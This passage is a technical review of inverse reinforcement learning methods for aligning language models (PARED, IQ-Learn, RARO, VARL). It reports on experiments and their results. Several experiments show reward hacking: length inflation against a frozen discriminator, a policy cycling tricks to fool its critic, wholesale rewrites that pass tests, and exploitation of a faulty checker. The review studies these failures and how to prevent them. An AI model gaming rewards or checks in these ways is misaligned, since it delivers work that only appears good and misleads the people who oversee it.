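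Sun and van der Schaar point out in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) that these dynamics are deterministic and fully known. Researchers therefore avoid two difficulties of the robot experiments. They don't have to learn a model of the dynamics, and they can start a practice run in the middle of any demonstration by loading the text up to that point.

The learner still has to generate practice answers, and the reward still has to be refitted. A model can train on all the tokens of a recorded answer at once, but it has to write its own answers one token at a time. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, timed training and generation at Google DeepMind. For a model with about 3 billion parameters, an ordinary training update on one batch took 1.0 seconds, while generating a batch of answers of the same size took 1.8 seconds.

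Interaction may also help less with text than with driving. In a toy problem with a 10% chance of slipping off the path, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that interaction raised the success rate by more than 11% when the agent could step back onto the path, but made little difference when it could not. They argue that text resembles the second case, since a model cannot delete a token it has written. However, a model can write that its last attempt was wrong and try again, as some of the models below learned to do.

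### Copying answers, comparing them and inferring a reward

Developers usually train on written demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning. It raises the probability of each token in the expert's answer given the text before it. Treating the whole answer as one decision doesn't by itself change the training objective, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which fine-tuning already maximises.

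That objective heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something experts write. The model therefore spreads its probability over every style in the demonstrations, including styles it cannot imitate well. Sun and van der Schaar contrast this with the reverse objective, which penalises answers that experts would rarely write and so lets the model concentrate on a few good kinds. The reverse objective requires the expert's probability for the model's own answers, which demonstrations don't supply but a discriminator can estimate.

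The more common source of rewards for language models is human preferences. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The standard model of their choices, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

where r is the reward to be learned. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, people should pick it 73% of the time. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a question changes none of these probabilities, so the reward is ambiguous here too. According to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, fixing the reward of one reference answer makes it unique.

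Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π₀. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

for a question x and an answer y. This is the maximum entropy model again, with π₀ as its starting point, so a reward can be inferred from demonstrations with the same kind of gradient as for the taxi routes. There are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible answers of just 100 tokens, far too many to sum for Z, so every method below works from samples.

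Solving the formula for r shows that the reward β · log(π_E/π₀), plus a constant for each question, reproduces the expert's policy π_E. Fine-tuning also aims to reproduce that policy, so with unlimited data, a reward flexible enough to take this form would give the same result. An inferred reward can therefore help only if its form is simple enough to generalise better from limited data, or if training with it on the model's own answers corrects errors that fine-tuning leaves behind.

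Sun and van der Schaar object that preference labels are noisy and expensive, and that private data cannot always be shared with outside annotators. But preference data usually compare two answers from the same model, so quality is one of the few differences between them. An expert's answer differs from a model's in many ways unrelated to quality, and a reward learned from demonstrations can come to depend on any of these differences.

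### PARED: a reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, a method whose reward depends on only eight numbers per answer. A separate language model (Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters) supplies two of them by rating the answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Five more measure how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics, which a program finds from words that tend to occur together. The last is the answer's length in tokens.

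A logistic discriminator, one of the simplest classifiers, estimates the probability that an answer came from the expert:

D = σ(w · P₂(φ) + b), with reward r = log D

Here φ contains the eight features, P₂ adds their squares and pairwise products to make 44 terms, and σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A discriminator of this form can do no better than guessing if and only if the averages of all 44 terms are the same for the expert and the model. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Because log D is negative, it would push the model towards short answers if every token received a reward, but PARED gives each answer only one reward, at its end.

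Training alternates between two steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each question, and the discriminator is refitted. Half the weight in the fit goes to the original data and half to recent answers, together with the expert's answers to the same questions.
2. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

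The main experiment used questions from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than a human wrote the demonstrations, answering each question once for an adult and once for a child. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. It served both audiences, but each audience had its own discriminator.

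Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model on 400 new questions per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and the win rates leave out pairs on which its two verdicts disagreed:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
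| Ratings as the reward | 72.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then ratings as the reward | 73.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |

With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning, and combining the two added almost nothing. With 4,000, fine-tuning did better than PARED, and the combination did best. This fits the argument for simple rewards, since a reward with few parameters should have its greatest advantage when data are scarce.

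The rows with ratings as the reward show whether the demonstrations matter. In these runs, the discriminator is removed and the reward is the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. Starting from the original model, this worked as well as PARED, so the inferred part of the reward added nothing measurable in that case. Starting from the fine-tuned model, training on ratings alone made the model worse, while PARED made it better. Higher ratings evidently do not always mean a better model, and the demonstrations helped to show how the ratings should count.

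Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes less compute because it adjusts the policy directly, without learning a separate reward or generating new answers. It treats the expert's answer as preferred to a saved answer from the model. After fine-tuning, DPO scored within four points of PARED, and their 95% intervals overlap.

### Does the gain hold elsewhere?

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learner, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and with a different set of questions answered by DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding PARED to fine-tuning raised the score from 50.1% to 61.8% with Gemma and from 56.1% to 66.6% on the new questions. PARED improved a fine-tuned model in all four settings, by about 7 to 12 points, which is good evidence that the demonstrations contained information that fine-tuning had not extracted.

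The source of PARED's improvement is less clear. With Gemma, using the plain ratings as the reward after fine-tuning reached 75.9%, far above PARED, so learned weights are not always better than equal ones. The improvement also did not come from closer imitation, since a measure of the distance between the fine-tuned Qwen model's features and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during PARED training. The judge's ratings may partly reflect a stylistic bias, and the intervals account only for the limited number of test questions, not for variation between training runs.

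PARED takes much more computation than fine-tuning, which made one pass through 4,000 recorded answers. PARED used 80,000 new answers (64 in each of 1,250 steps), and each needed two ratings from a model nine times the learner's size. Refitting the discriminator is quick because it has only 44 weights and a constant.

### Longer answers for more reward

Refitting is meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward. To test this, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once, froze it and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model on it. GPT-5.1's answers had been longer than the original model's, so the frozen reward contained positive weights on length. For adults, with length ℓ measured in units of 2,048 tokens, they were

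2.57 · ℓ + 2.75 · ℓ²

The learner's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By this formula, that growth alone multiplies the odds that an answer came from the expert by more than ten, ignoring the terms that combine length with other features. By the end, the discriminator rated a random answer from the learner as more expert-like than a random expert answer 92% of the time. But in the judge's comparisons, the learner's win rate was 58.1%, down from the 79.0% that fine-tuning had reached before this training began.

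This is the same fault as in CoastRunners. Length had distinguished the expert's answers from the original model's, but longer answers were not better. A learner can exploit an inferred reward, as it can a hand-written one, by going beyond the range of behaviour on which the reward was a good guide.

With refitting, answers grew only to 648 tokens. Once the learner's answers are longer than the expert's, length counts against the expert's answers, so refitting lowers the weight on length. The frozen reward did not cause the same runaway growth when training started from the original model, so the outcome also depends on which model training starts from.

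A simpler remedy was to delete the length feature. With it gone, the frozen reward reached 83.7% after fine-tuning, and the refitted one 84.6%. A fixed reward can therefore train a model about as well as one that keeps changing, if someone has removed the features the model can exploit. That was possible here because the features have names, so anyone can read the weight on length. The five topics are harder to interpret because the program that finds them does not name them.

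Without length as a feature, PARED also reached 84.6% from the original model with no fine-tuning, compared with 72.1% when length was included. The two figures come from separate rounds of judging, but fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations scored almost the same in both rounds (57.9% and 58.0%). The choice of features may therefore matter more than the choice between fine-tuning and IRL.

The frozen reward is weaker at choosing among existing answers. When it picked the best of 16 answers from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge preferred its choice to a random alternative 58.2% of the time. The 16 answers were often similar, so its choice often differed little from the alternative.

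### Two approaches from 2024

Earlier researchers had tried to avoid adversarial training because of its cost and instability. Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn, which represents policy and reward by a single value function. For each token a that the expert wrote after the text s, they minimise

−log π(a|s) + λ · [ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · v(s′) ]²

where s′ is the text with the new token and v is a value computed from the model's own output scores. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The bracket is, apart from a scale factor, the reward that IQ-Learn attributes to the token, so the second term discourages large rewards. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.5 and γ is 1, the penalty is zero when the value falls by 0.69 and 0.48 · λ when it stays the same. The model thus has to take account of how each token changes the value of the text, and setting λ to zero gives back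 plain fine-tuning.

The method needs no generated answers. Each update took 4% longer than a fine-tuning update on the smallest model and 31% longer on the largest. The method brought small gains in summarising and school mathematics and produced more varied answers. In English-to-German translation, the setting that did best on validation data raised the score for overlap with reference translations from 32.3 to 34.6 out of 100. A version that also trained on generated answers scored barely better but produced even more varied answers.

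The team then compared the implied rewards with each task's usual measure of quality, using the version with some generated answers. The rank correlation was 0.64 with one standard measure for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics, where a single number at the end decides whether an answer is right. Plain fine-tuning gave correlations near zero. The rewards evidently contain information about quality, but the team did not train a new model on them.

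They also tried GAIL, and had to start it from a fine-tuned model to keep it stable. With a second family of models, PaLM 2, they found it very hard to stabilise at all. The sign of the reward caused part of the problem, as it did with the walking robots. When rewards were positive, the model often wrote up to the maximum length.

Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator only once. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4, while the learners were the much smaller GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, and they worried that a discriminator comparing the two might simply recognise the verbs and formatting GPT-4 uses most. They therefore fine-tuned the learner on the demonstrations first, then trained the discriminator to tell the learner's answers before fine-tuning from its answers afterwards.

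PARED's experiments support this worry. Its discriminators ranked a random demonstration above a random answer from the other model 87.5% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, once with the instructions for demonstrations and once without, the figure fell to 67.6%. The discriminators were therefore probably recognising GPT-5.1 in much of what looked like success at recognising good answers.

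Sun and van der Schaar used their reward to select the best of many answers from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 compared the selected answers with those of the fine-tuned model itself and with those selected by a reward model trained on preferences:

| Task and comparison | Inferred reward better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, against fine-tuning | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness, against the preference reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
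| Helpfulness, against fine-tuning | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness, against the preference reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The inferred reward was better for harmlessness and slightly worse for helpfulness, so demonstrations could replace preference labels on these tasks. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which favours a reward learned from its answers. Using a reward to select answers is also a less demanding test than training a model with it, as was true of selecting the robot arm's paths.

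### A critic that can declare a tie

Unlike PARED, *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) makes the reward model as capable as the policy. Its method, RARO, uses one language model for both roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it reasons about that answer and the expert's, then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

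The critic earns 1 for a correct choice and, on the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for declaring a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Guessing earns the critic 0.5 on average, so declaring a tie is better unless its choice has more than a 55% chance of being correct. This keeps the reward from becoming random as the policy's answers become more like the expert's. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time.

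The demonstrations contain only final answers, so the model has to find its own way of reasoning. Cai and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic puzzle (combine four numbers to make 24), on general mathematics and on poetry. For poems, the table gives the share that GPT-5 preferred to the human original:

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
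|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On the puzzle, the model trained with IRL tried combinations, labeling results too high or too low, until it found a solution. The fine-tuned model did none of this. IRL clearly adds something to fine-tuning here, because copying final answers teaches a model very little about how to reach them.

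The mathematical results need qualifying because the critic is given the correct answer beside the model's and can detect when the two agree, which is most of what an answer checker does. The critic has no such shortcut for poetry, where the gain is still large but was measured only by a single language model's preferences.

Each RARO training step took longer than a step with an answer checker, by 15% on the puzzle and 32% on mathematics. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic first has to learn to judge answers. The 7-billion-parameter runs used 32 graphics processors, compared with eight for fine-tuning.

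When the critic trained only on recent answers, the policy exploited it by cycling through a set of tricks, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. After about 300 steps the critic's performance swung wildly, and eventually it output a tie every time. Cai and colleagues fixed this by drawing half of the critic's examples from all earlier answers, much as adversarial IRL had trained its discriminator on samples from earlier rounds. The rewards still oscillated on poetry.

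They also report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that its explanations do not form a stable set of criteria. The finished critic is still useful in mathematics, where using it to judge a knockout tournament between 16 answers raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The same procedure left the win rate for poems at 25.0%.

### Combining demonstrations with tests

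Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues introduced in 2026, has no critic that a policy could fool in this way. As Wiliński and colleagues describe it, the method runs the demonstrations and the learner's answers through a frozen language model and uses that model's internal activations as features. It rewards the learner for bringing the average features of its answers closer to those of the demonstrations. This is again close to Abbeel and Ng's idea, but with thousands of features that nobody had to design and that are hard to interpret. The learner still has to generate answers throughout training, and the method keeps an ordinary fine-tuning term in its objective.

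For many tasks, a program can check part of what matters. A bug fix either passes its tests or fails them, but a fix that rewrites the whole file is of little use to the programmer who has to maintain it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore multiply the two signals in a method called VARL:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) · D

where D is a discriminator's probability that a human wrote the answer. A wrong fix earns 0 however human it looks. A correct fix that looks human might earn 0.5, and a correct rewrite 0.05. Using log D here would be a disaster, because a correct answer would then earn a negative reward and a wrong one zero, so the model would learn to fail.

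Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 human bug fixes. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. The model trained on the tests alone rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept edits small but produced no more correct ones, so the demonstrations evidently taught the model what a fix looks like without teaching it whether a fix works.

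In story writing, with a language model's verdict in place of the tests, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Its stories also stayed more varied than those from training on the verdict alone.

VARL's inferred reward can also protect a written reward from exploitation. In a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, a model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the fault. Adding the discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model rarely exploited the fault, presumably because answers that do so look nothing like the demonstrations. This protection depends on the discriminator's input. When it received complete stories, length became a shortcut again and training grew unstable, according to Wiliński and colleagues, so Damani and colleagues gave it short summaries instead.
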